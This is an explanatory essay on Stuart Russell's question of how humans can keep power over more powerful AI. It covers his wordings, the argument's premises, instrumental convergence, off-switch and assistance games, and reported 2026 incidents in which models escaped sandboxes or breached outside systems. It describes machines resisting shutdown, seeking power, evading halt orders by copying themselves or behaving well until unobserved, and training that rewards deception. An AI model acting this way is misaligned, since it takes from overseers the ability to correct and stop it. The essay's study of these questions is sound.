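# Stuart Russell's question "How do we retain power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves?"

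## How Russell has worded the question, and who has repeated it

Stuart Russell is a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. He sums up the long-run danger of AI by asking, "How do we retain power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He has put the question to lecture audiences, newspapers and the United States Senate. His wording varies, sometimes in ways that change the question's meaning.

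The entities Russell has in mind are general-purpose AI systems, which many people call artificial general intelligence or AGI. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, defines them as machines that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". Consciousness is not one of those dimensions. Russell wrote there that the worry is competence, as it is for a chess player who is losing to a better program.

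His notion of intelligence also has little to do with inner life. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. The definition covers both people and machines. Perceiving, learning and inventing count only insofar as they help the agent act successfully. An agent that is more intelligent in this sense achieves its objectives more often, so "more intelligent than us" comes close to meaning "more powerful than us".

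Russell calls the difficulty of keeping systems more powerful than us under human control "the problem of control"; other writers call it "the control problem". His question uses the word "power" in two senses. An entity is more powerful than we are if it can bring about more in the world (power to), and we have power over it if we decide what it does or what happens to it. Russell is therefore asking how we can keep giving orders, forever, to entities that can do more than we can.

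### The wordings in order of date

*Human Compatible* contains two versions of the question a few pages apart. In the preface, Russell describes the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". In the first chapter, he says that we are planning to make entities far more powerful than humans and asks, "How do we ensure that they never, ever have power over us?" The preface also uses the word "forever", but in a promise that the last part of the book will suggest how to make sure machines remain beneficial to humans.

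Russell put the question on a slide in his talk *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, given in Vienna in September 2020. He first stated that AI systems will eventually make better real-world decisions than humans. Below that he wrote, "how do we retain power over entities more powerful than us, for ever?"

Russell may have used the sentence in either of two talks before Vienna. He had lectured in New York under nearly the same title by February 2020, when the Carnegie Council (2020) interviewed him about it. He used the title again for a keynote to the European Conference on AI on August 30, nine days before Vienna, according to *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), which describes the work of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research centre he founded.

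The problem reached a much larger public in 2021, when Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures. He recorded the four lectures in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle in early November, and the BBC broadcast them weekly in December. Russell puts the audience in the tens of millions. The last lecture was about human control over increasingly capable systems. UKRI, the British research funding body, listed it for December 22 in its announcement *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021).

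Russell raised the question in an interview with *The Times* in May 2023. The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'* reported his words: "How do you maintain power over entities more powerful than you – forever?" He added, "If you don't have an answer, then stop doing the research." Russell had replaced the "we" of the Vienna slide with "you" and made having an answer a condition for continuing to develop AI. Two months earlier he had signed an open letter, along with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, against what the signatories called an out-of-control race between AI laboratories.

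Russell gave a milder version of the question in the opening paragraph of his Senate testimony of July 25, 2023. He said that his research over the past decade had focused on the problem of control: how do we "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us"? He then asked how to ensure that AI systems are safe and beneficial for humans. He added that neither question is purely technological and that regulation has a huge part in answering both, but he did not call for a halt to AI development in that paragraph.

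Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, reused the paragraph almost word for word on December 6, for a Senate forum on AI whose title included the phrase "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". He repeated the question at the start of the part on the risks of general-purpose AI. He also made his practical demand more definite, writing that developers should have to show regulators rigorously that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. This is close to the logic of the *Times* interview, that developers without an answer should not release their systems, but it adds a regulator.

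Russell has kept using the question since. In a July 2024 talk, he answered it with "Obviously, we can't". In January 2026, he appeared under the Vienna title again, in a Munich session with Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*.

### A close parallel from a Berkeley course

A similar sentence predates the book. Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, collects more than thirty published definitions of the control problem in his survey *On Controllability of AI*. The last describes a long-term problem for society, the question of which principles of mathematics and engineering would let people "maintain sufficient control, indefinitely, over entities substantially more intelligent" than they are, and "in that sense more powerful". A second question is whether anyone could offer a formal solution that guarantees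 safety before such machines go into use.

This wording closely resembles the Vienna slide. Both have the open-ended duration, the word "entities" and the puzzle of holding on to something stronger than oneself. Yampolskiy cites the web page of a Berkeley graduate course, *Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence*, and credits it to "Critch, A., et al.", with the date 2018. The "et al." may include Russell. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), an earlier account of the Berkeley centre's work, lists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell as the teachers of that course in autumn 2018.

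Most of the question had appeared at Berkeley by autumn 2018, in a text from a course that Russell co-taught, about a year before *Human Compatible* came out. The evidence doesn't support attributing the sentence to a single author. Critch's name comes first in both places, but alphabetical order would also put it first. He may have drafted the sentence and Russell sharpened it later, or Russell may already have been saying something like it in class.

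Yampolskiy's list also includes an older formulation that is certainly Russell's, from his 2017 essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. There the problem is to keep AI systems "strictly under human control", however intelligent they are, with no mention of power or duration.

### What changes between the versions

Taking the sentences apart makes the differences easier to see.

| Date | Where | What humans are to have | For how long |
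|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Essay, in Yampolskiy | Strict control | Not stated |
| Autumn 2018 | Berkeley course page, in Yampolskiy | "Sufficient control" | "Indefinitely" |
| 2019 | Russell, preface | "Absolute power" over machines | Not stated |
| 2019 | Russell, chapter 1 | Freedom from the machines' power | "Never, ever" |
| September 2020 | Russell, Vienna slides | Power over the entities | "For ever" |
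| May 2023 | *Times* interview, in The Independent | Power over the entities | "Forever" |
| July and December 2023 | Russell and Russell, Senate texts | Power over the entities | "Forever" |

Russell had dropped the word "absolute" by the time of the Vienna slides, but he does not seem to have lowered the standard he holds developers to. Among the later texts, both Senate documents state that we do not know how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that AGI systems stay safe and beneficial, and in the December statement Russell says that every state has an interest in AI systems remaining "entirely under human control". The course page's "sufficient" would fit a retreat from total control to something less, but perhaps he dropped "absolute" only because "absolute power" has unpleasant political associations.

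The more substantial change is that Russell moved "forever" from the machines' being beneficial, in the preface, to human power, in Vienna and afterwards. On another of the Vienna slides he defines a machine as beneficial to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve our objectives. A machine could satisfy that definition with nobody in charge of it, as a good trustee looks after a child's money without taking the child's instructions. Asking for beneficial machines forever is therefore not the same as asking for power over them forever. But the "never, ever" of the first chapter had already attached permanence to power in 2019, though in the negative, so the dates shouldn't be given too much weight.

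The chapter 1 wording, "never have power over us", requires less in one respect than the later wording on the Vienna slide, because we could be independent of the machines without controlling them. Suppose very capable machines left for some distant place and took no further interest in people. They would have no power over us, so the condition in chapter 1 would hold. But we would have no power over them either, so we would have failed by the standard of the Vienna slide.

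The later wording is looser in one way, though. If people keep a working off-switch while machines run the food supply, one could reasonably say that humans have retained power, even though the machines also have a lot of power over them. Only the preface's "absolute power" excludes both this case and the departed machines, which makes it the most demanding version.

In the Senate testimony, Russell adds a prediction to the question by changing the slide's "entities more powerful than ourselves" to entities that "will eventually become" more powerful than us. He had made the same prediction in Vienna, but in a separate line above the question. Because the prediction is now part of the question, a senator who doubts that such machines are coming has to dispute the premise before trying to answer.

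### What Turing said in 1951

On the Vienna slide, Russell introduces his question as "Turing's point". At the opening of the slides, he quotes two sentences from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science. Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not ask Russell's question in the quoted passage. The December 2023 statement gives the source as *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, a lecture Turing delivered to the 51 Society in Manchester in 1951.

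In these two sentences, Turing predicts that machines will take control. He doesn't mention retaining power or ask how to do it. Russell turned this prediction into a problem for engineers to solve, which is a reasonable response to an alarming forecast, but the question is Russell's reconstruction. In the December statement he goes further and writes that Turing "viewed the problem as insoluble". The two sentences are some evidence for that, but they are also consistent with Turing never having looked for a solution.

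A second text from the same year is easily confused with the first. In a BBC radio talk quoted in BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Turing wondered where we would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than we do. His example of a way to keep the machines "in a subservient position" was "turning off the power at strategic moments", where "power" means electricity. "Even if we could" do so, he said, humanity should "feel greatly humbled".

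In the Manchester lecture, Turing describes the machines as in control. In the radio talk he grants, at least for the sake of argument, that people might keep them down, and finds the situation humbling all the same. The words "Even if we could" commit him to very little, so they don't show that he believed in the off-switch. But his willingness to entertain human control is hard to reconcile with the claim that he thought the problem insoluble. In a clip from the AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, Russell remarks that it "doesn't take a genius" to see that making something smarter than you might cause trouble, then traces the problem to Turing's lectures of 1951 and to the radio talk.

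### How others have repeated it

The version from chapter 1 of the book was the first to spread, at least in the press. *Skeptic* magazine's *Stuart Russell — Human Compatible* (2020), which announced an interview with Russell that June, opened with "How can we ensure AI never have power over us?" An interview in the NZ Herald quotes him saying the book's question and the sentence before it, word for word. He may have recited them from memory, or the interviewer may have copied them from the book.

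Those who restate the problem in their own words tend to replace "power" with "control". In the Berkeley centre's 2020 report, Russell and his staff describe its aim as AI systems over which humans "can retain control", even as the systems approach or exceed human-level decision-making, and the 2022 report repeats the sentence. UKRI's notice for the last Reith Lecture also refers to control. Yampolskiy, after a long list of other formulations, defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". His list includes another of Russell's formulations, from *Human Compatible*, about whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" beside much more intelligent machines, which accompanies Russell's comparison of humanity to the gorillas.

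Russell himself also substitutes "control" for "power" when he is talking less formally. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that companies should not be pursuing general-purpose AI until they can answer the question "how do we retain control over these systems". He had put the same condition to *The Times*. "Control" is the milder word, and an engineer can take it as a technical specification for a machine. "Power over" suggests a relation between parties with their own goals, and much of the later criticism of Russell's question starts from that suggestion.

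The German journalist Tanit Koch, writing about the Munich session of January 2026, combined the vocabularies of power and control. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, she paraphrases Russell as saying that intelligence grants us dominion over the world, and that once we create "entities more powerful than ourselves", the question is how to "retain control for ever". Unlike most of the short versions, her paraphrase includes the reason for thinking that greater intelligence would bring greater power.

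## The argument behind the question, premise by premise

Russell's question is hard only for someone who already accepts the argument behind it. He seldom sets that argument out as a list, but it has four steps:

1. Human power over the world comes from human intelligence.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than humans.
3. So machines will become more powerful than humans.
4. The less powerful cannot hold power over the more powerful forever.

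If all four are true, people will eventually lose power over the machines, and Russell's question has no answer. When Russell told an audience in 2024 that "obviously, we can't", he in effect accepted the last step as it stands.

### Two readings of "more powerful"

If "more powerful" means able to bring about more in the world (power to), the question is coherent. A horse can pull far more than its rider, but the rider still decides where they go.

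If "more powerful" instead means having power over us, Russell would be asking how we can keep the final say over entities that have the final say over us. That is a contradiction, because two parties can each have some power over the other, but they can't both have the final say on the same decision.

So the charitable reading of "more powerful" is "power to". On that reading, the fourth step is no longer true by definition. It needs an argument that an entity able to do more than we can will eventually be able to overrule us, and that it will do so. Much of the dispute over Russell's argument is about whether it will.

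### The gorilla problem

Russell's case for linking intelligence to power is a comparison with gorillas, which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces from *Human Compatible*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can avoid ending up in the same position beside much more intelligent machines. He had already used the example in 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*

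Gorillas are stronger than people, so the comparison shows that physical strength doesn't determine which species is in charge. But it doesn't show that intelligence alone does. Transpolitica lists three ways humans dominate gorillas, elephants and tigers: technology, strength of numbers and cunning. Only cunning is a trait of the individual, and even a clever person alone in a forest without tools is no match for a tiger.

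Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of much AI forecasting, build on this gap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor stand-in for it. Human biology has hardly changed since ancient times, while human power has grown enormously through knowledge and technology. As dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people worried about superintelligence treat a more capable model as more or less bound to become a more powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor think instead that people decide how much power a capable system gets, so they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

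This is a fair correction to the first premise, which should credit human power to intelligence plus a great deal of accumulated knowledge and cooperation. It weakens the third premise less, because machines can draw on the same knowledge and their owners can run many copies of them. It also isn't clear that people will ration power carefully when they can make money by handing it out. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a different objection, which is that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually, but this doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

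One of Russell's own examples supports both sides. In a 2019 online argument, he said that Facebook's platform was "not super-smart but it is super-powerful", because it reaches billions of people for hours a day. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, since the power came from a company's decision to connect a simple algorithm to a huge audience. It also supports Russell, since the company did make that decision and gave the algorithm an objective, maximising clicks, that the company later dropped.

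We also differ from the gorillas in that we have some influence over AI, whereas their ancestors had none over how humans turned out. Russell grants this in his book when he compares superintelligent AI to the arrival of an alien civilisation and says that AI, unlike aliens, is something "over which we have some say".

### Whether machines will become more intelligent

Some critics deny that the second premise means anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees". One species can have an overall advantage over another without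 being better on every dimension.

The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a related doubt when he debated Russell in June 2020, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. He thought people often used "superintelligence" as a synonym for magic, and pointed out that even a brilliant machine must learn about the physical world through experiments, which take as long as the physical processes they study. Russell answered with the example of the board game Go, which machines already played better than humans. A Go program sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses among a couple of hundred moves. In the real world, much is hidden, the rules have to be learned, and plans run for years. Russell argued that researchers are removing Go's simplifications a few at a time, and that a system that could cope without any of them would generally make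 better decisions than people. He expected this by the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did.

Progress since then has been fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and doubling about every 3.6 months. Forecasters have underestimated this pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that by early March a new model had reached about 12 hours and her software forecasts already felt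 "much too conservative".

AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this inside one leading developer. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative.

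The evidence is weaker for tasks where success is hard to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So machines don't yet exceed humans "in every relevant dimension", as Russell's definition of general-purpose AI requires. But the second premise is a prediction, and the evidence for it is much stronger now than when Russell wrote his book.

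### Whether capable machines would seek power

Pinker objected mainly that people like Russell confuse intelligence with dominance. Humans have both, he argued, because natural selection made our ancestors compete for mates and scarce resources. The goal people give a machine need not be domination. Comparisons with chimpanzees or defeated armies depend on the assumption that anything smarter than us must be our competitor.

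Russell replied that nobody serious thinks the danger is a will to dominate. He was concerned about the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective. He argued that any list of goals will always leave things out. For example, no list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, since nobody is proposing to change it, but people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser tends to push omitted things to extremes if that helps it achieve the listed goals. Pinker thought engineers would never give such a system control of the planet without testing it. Russell doubted that anyone could test a system more powerful than the human race, given that billions of trial multiplications had failed to reveal the bug in Intel's Pentium chip.

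In 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI researcher, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in an article that intelligence no more produces a drive for domination than horns do. Russell's reply, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, used an example to show how a machine could come to resist being switched off. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

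If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of the person switching the robot off is *p*, then leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* on average and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot therefore does better by pressing the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though its design includes no survival instinct.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because other people or protective robots would retaliate. If an attack makes the robot lose its coffee with probability *q*, pressing the button is worth only 1 − *q*, and the robot should press only when *q* is smaller than *p*. Russell correctly complained that Zador had changed the example, but the new version shows why the robot's strength matters. *q* is lower for a stronger robot, so a robot that is harmless while weak can become dangerous as it gets stronger, even if its goal stays the same.

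LeCun's answer was to add safeguards to the objective. A large enough penalty for harming people stops the robot from pressing the button, but it doesn't keep people in charge. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off-switch, and Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things to avoid. LeCun would then add another term to the objective, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. This is sensible engineering while people can still change the objective, but Russell is asking whether they will be able to.

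Neither Russell nor LeCun established how common the coffee robot's situation would be. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who blogs as turntrout, makes this criticism in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He argues that they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that machines learn to seek it. Russell's example proves that seeking power can be the best plan. LeCun never showed that safeguards would usually prevent machines from seeking it.

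Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is more specific about when machines would have reason to seek power. It concentrates on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems must also make and carry out plans towards objectives, and understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. If such a system's objectives conflict with ours, it has a reason to seek power, because power is useful for almost any plan. Pinker's phone makes no plans, so it is weak evidence about machines that do. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

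### When superior strength makes a control problem

A model by the economist Joshua Gans, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), shows how much the argument depends on a conflict of interests. Gans imagines a "jungle" economy with no property rights, where any agent can take everything a weaker agent has. Someone who switches on an AI in this jungle faces a control problem only if three conditions are all met: the AI's interests differ from theirs, the AI wants more resources than they and everyone weaker hold, and the AI is stronger than they are.

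Russell's third premise supplies only the last condition. Even in the jungle model, a stronger machine that shares our goals, or wants very little, leaves us our resources. The model also favors the pessimist's conclusion in one respect, because it excludes coalitions among the weak.

Gans also argues that if an AI can gain power only by switching on a separate, specialised AI, it faces the same control problem that we do. It will refuse to switch the other AI on because it could lose everything to it. This offers no reassurance if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, a possibility he leaves open.

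### Weaker parties who stay in charge

Presidents and company owners routinely direct people who are cleverer than they are. This is a better counterexample to the third premise than to the fourth, because these subordinates are more intelligent than their leaders but not more powerful. A president can dismiss a physicist on the staff, and thousands of other people will follow the president's orders and not hers. Pay, law and the threat of replacement keep the arrangement going. It fails when the staff hold the force themselves, as when the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, killed several of them. A leader's safety therefore depends on each clever subordinate being weaker than everyone else combined, which may not be true of the entities in Russell's question.

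Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in 2025 that the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby. He suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. The baby has no law or money behind it, but it gets its way because evolution has made its mother care about its crying. In Gans's terms, their interests don't conflict enough for her superior strength to cause harm.

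However, "control" is too strong a word for this. The baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. She looks after its interests without taking its orders, and whether humans should be content with that is a separate question. The arrangement also ends when the baby grows up. Neither case shows a weaker party keeping the final say indefinitely over a stronger one with opposing interests, but both show that the fourth premise needs the qualifier "with opposing interests".

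### What "forever" requires

Russell told Pinker that having power over AI forever, however powerful it becomes, is "a big ask". If there is a constant risk each year that people lose control permanently, however low, the chance of keeping control forever is zero. Suppose the risk is 1% a year. The chance that people still have control after 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and after 1,000 years it is about 1 in 23,000. A smaller risk only slows the decline. At one in a million per year, the chance takes a million years to fall to about 37%.

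Now suppose that the risk starts at 1% and halves every year. The chance of never losing control is

0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × … ≈ 0.98

or about 98%, because all the yearly risks to the end of time add up to only 2%. In general, if the risk in year *t* is *r_t* (and never reaches 1), the chance of keeping control forever is above zero exactly when the sum of all the *r_t* is finite. "Forever" therefore requires risk that keeps falling fast enough.

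A falling yearly risk is not enough by itself to keep people in control forever. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and people are certain to lose control eventually. But after a million years they would still have about an 87% chance of being in charge. Most of us would settle for that, so we don't need control to last literally forever.

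The same arithmetic applies to a remark by Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, who moderated the 2019 argument. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the conflict between machines' objectives and ours, while Russell was not. Those are very good odds for a single gamble, but if humanity repeats it every year, the chance of succeeding every time falls to 37% over a thousand years. This is one reason to want a mathematical guarantee, as Russell does. The proof's assumptions might be wrong, but if they hold, the guarantee applies every year.

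In the same debate with Pinker, Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict further development or work out how to make AI safe. That is a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall, although growing capability would tend to raise it.

### Losing and regaining control in 2026

There have already been some early warnings. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might reach its "Critical" threshold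 for hacking ability. On September 20, a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

In November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

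Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four similar cases, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

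The Anthropic cases fit Russell's account of the danger better than the one Pinker attacked, because the models didn't need a will to dominate to go where they shouldn't. The cases are also evidence against Pinker's confidence in testing, since the breaches happened during the tests. But people noticed, stopped the models and repaired the gaps, so these aren't cases of machines taking power and keeping it. They suggest that losing control of present systems is often reversible, unlike the permanent loss in the arithmetic above.

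People may not be able to do the same with much stronger machines. A halt order that takes 35 seconds is useful against a model that isn't trying to defeat it. A machine capable enough to foresee the order could copy itself elsewhere first, or behave well until nobody thought of giving the order. A record of incidents that people noticed can't show how often they would miss such behavior. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) acknowledges a version of this difficulty. The company wants structured, evidence-based safety arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls them an aspiration because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Each repair lowers the risk from existing models, but each new model may add some back. A few months of incidents are far too little to tell whether the total risk is falling, let alone falling fast enough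 for people to keep control forever.

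## Russell's answer: a different, mathematical question

In his July 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell answered his own question with "Obviously, we can't". He then offered a replacement that he called "a bit less pessimistic": what mathematically defined problem could a machine solve such that we are guaranteed to be happy with the result, no matter how well the machine solves it?

The condition "however well" is the important one because a safeguard that relies on the machine being too weak to get around it will fail as the machine improves. Russell is looking for a problem where the machine's greater ability makes the result better for us.

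### Why fixed objectives and imitation fail

The standard model works for chess, where people can state the objective completely. Russell's favourite example of how it fails elsewhere is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Similarly, a machine told to prevent climate change might do exactly that by eliminating people, who cause it.

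In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the mistake to defining intelligence as success in achieving one's objectives. That definition suits people, who have their own objectives, but AI researchers also applied it to machines, which have to get their objectives from us.

Large language models don't fit this description well, since developers first train them to imitate human text. Russell thinks imitation is worse, because people write in pursuit of goals, and the simplest way for a model to imitate them may be to have goals of its own. The model would then pursue human goals for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. His example is the chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, a goal that is normal for a person but "deviant" for a machine.

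This argument is plausible but far from a proof, because a model could predict what an ambitious writer would say without becoming ambitious. After training a model to imitate people, developers also usually train it to produce answers that human raters approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled, so this training can reward deception. This is another case of the Midas problem, because the training objective is raters' approval rather than what people actually want.

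### What an assistance game is

In his Vienna slides, Russell gives three principles for a better design. The machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour provides evidence about them. An assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), expresses these principles mathematically.

The simplest version has two players, a human and a machine, acting in the same environment. At each step *t* the environment is in some state *s*, the human takes an action *h*, the machine takes an action *m*, and both receive the same payoff *r*(*s*, *h*, *m*; θ). The symbol θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises those probabilities as it watches what the human does. To solve the game is to find the pair of strategies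 that makes the expected total payoff

E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · r(s_t, h_t, m_t; θ) ]

as large as possible, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later payoffs less weight.

The players share a payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. In terms of Gans's jungle, Russell puts no limit on the machine's strength but removes the opposing interests.

The machine's uncertainty matters only if it can learn more about θ. If it can't, it might as well average over the possibilities and treat the average as a fixed objective. But if it can watch, ask or accept correction, a machine that does this ignores information it could use. The standard model is the special case in which the machine already knows θ.

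Learning θ from behaviour is hard because people make mistakes. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine might gradually shift them toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell lists both as open problems, along with how to weigh the interests of many people.

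### The off-switch game in numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a machine will let a person switch it off. The machine has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

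Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* with a numerical example that Neth (2025) reproduces in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice but doesn't know how much she would like it. As far as he can tell, its value to her is equally likely to be any number from −40 to +60.

If Rob books at once, the average value is +10. If he switches himself off, it is 0. If he asks Alice, and she knows what she wants, she approves the hotel only when its value is positive. The chance of that is 60%, and the average value in those cases is +30, so asking is worth

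0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Asking improves Rob's expected result by 8, which is the expected loss that Alice's veto prevents. The hotel is bad for her in 40% of cases, with an average loss of 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human decides rationally, waiting for her decision is never worse than the machine's best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. Rob lets Alice stop him because he can learn about his own goal from her choice, so he needs no instinct of obedience.

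### When waiting stops paying

Now suppose Alice decides wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the hotel is worth. When she is wrong she gets the hotel only if it is bad for her, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8 on average. Asking is then worth

(1 − e) × 18 + e × (−8) = 18 − 26e.

This falls below 10, the value of booking at once, when *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. Rob can tolerate a lot of error here, but much less if he is more confident that the hotel is good, as in Neth's second case, where he thinks the value lies between −10 and +90. If he believes it lies between +5 and +15, he gains nothing by asking Alice, even if she never makes mistakes, because she would approve every time.

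| Rob's belief about the value | Book at once | Ask a faultless Alice | Rob stops asking when her error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
| +5 to +15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

People are less likely to get a decision wrong when a lot depends on it, so a constant error rate slightly underrates Alice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human approve a plan of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, Alice would wrongly approve a hotel worth −5 about 38% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2% of the time. In Rob's original problem, she would be wrong in about 14% of cases overall, and asking her would still be worth about 16.5. With a constant 14% error rate, it would be worth about 14.4.

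Sometimes the machine ought to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a machine with the wrong beliefs could treat adults the same way.

Designers can't get around this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies defers more but is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company selling assistants would therefore be under pressure to sell confident ones.

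### A machine with the wrong beliefs

The theorem requires the machine to assign some probability to the truth about what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when a programming error breaks that condition.

In his game the machine chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the machine's reward function makes it value the risky plan at 2 or 54. A faulty machine takes the risky plan whatever the human says, so the human loses 50 in half of those cases, or 5% of all cases. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the human's expected result is negative.

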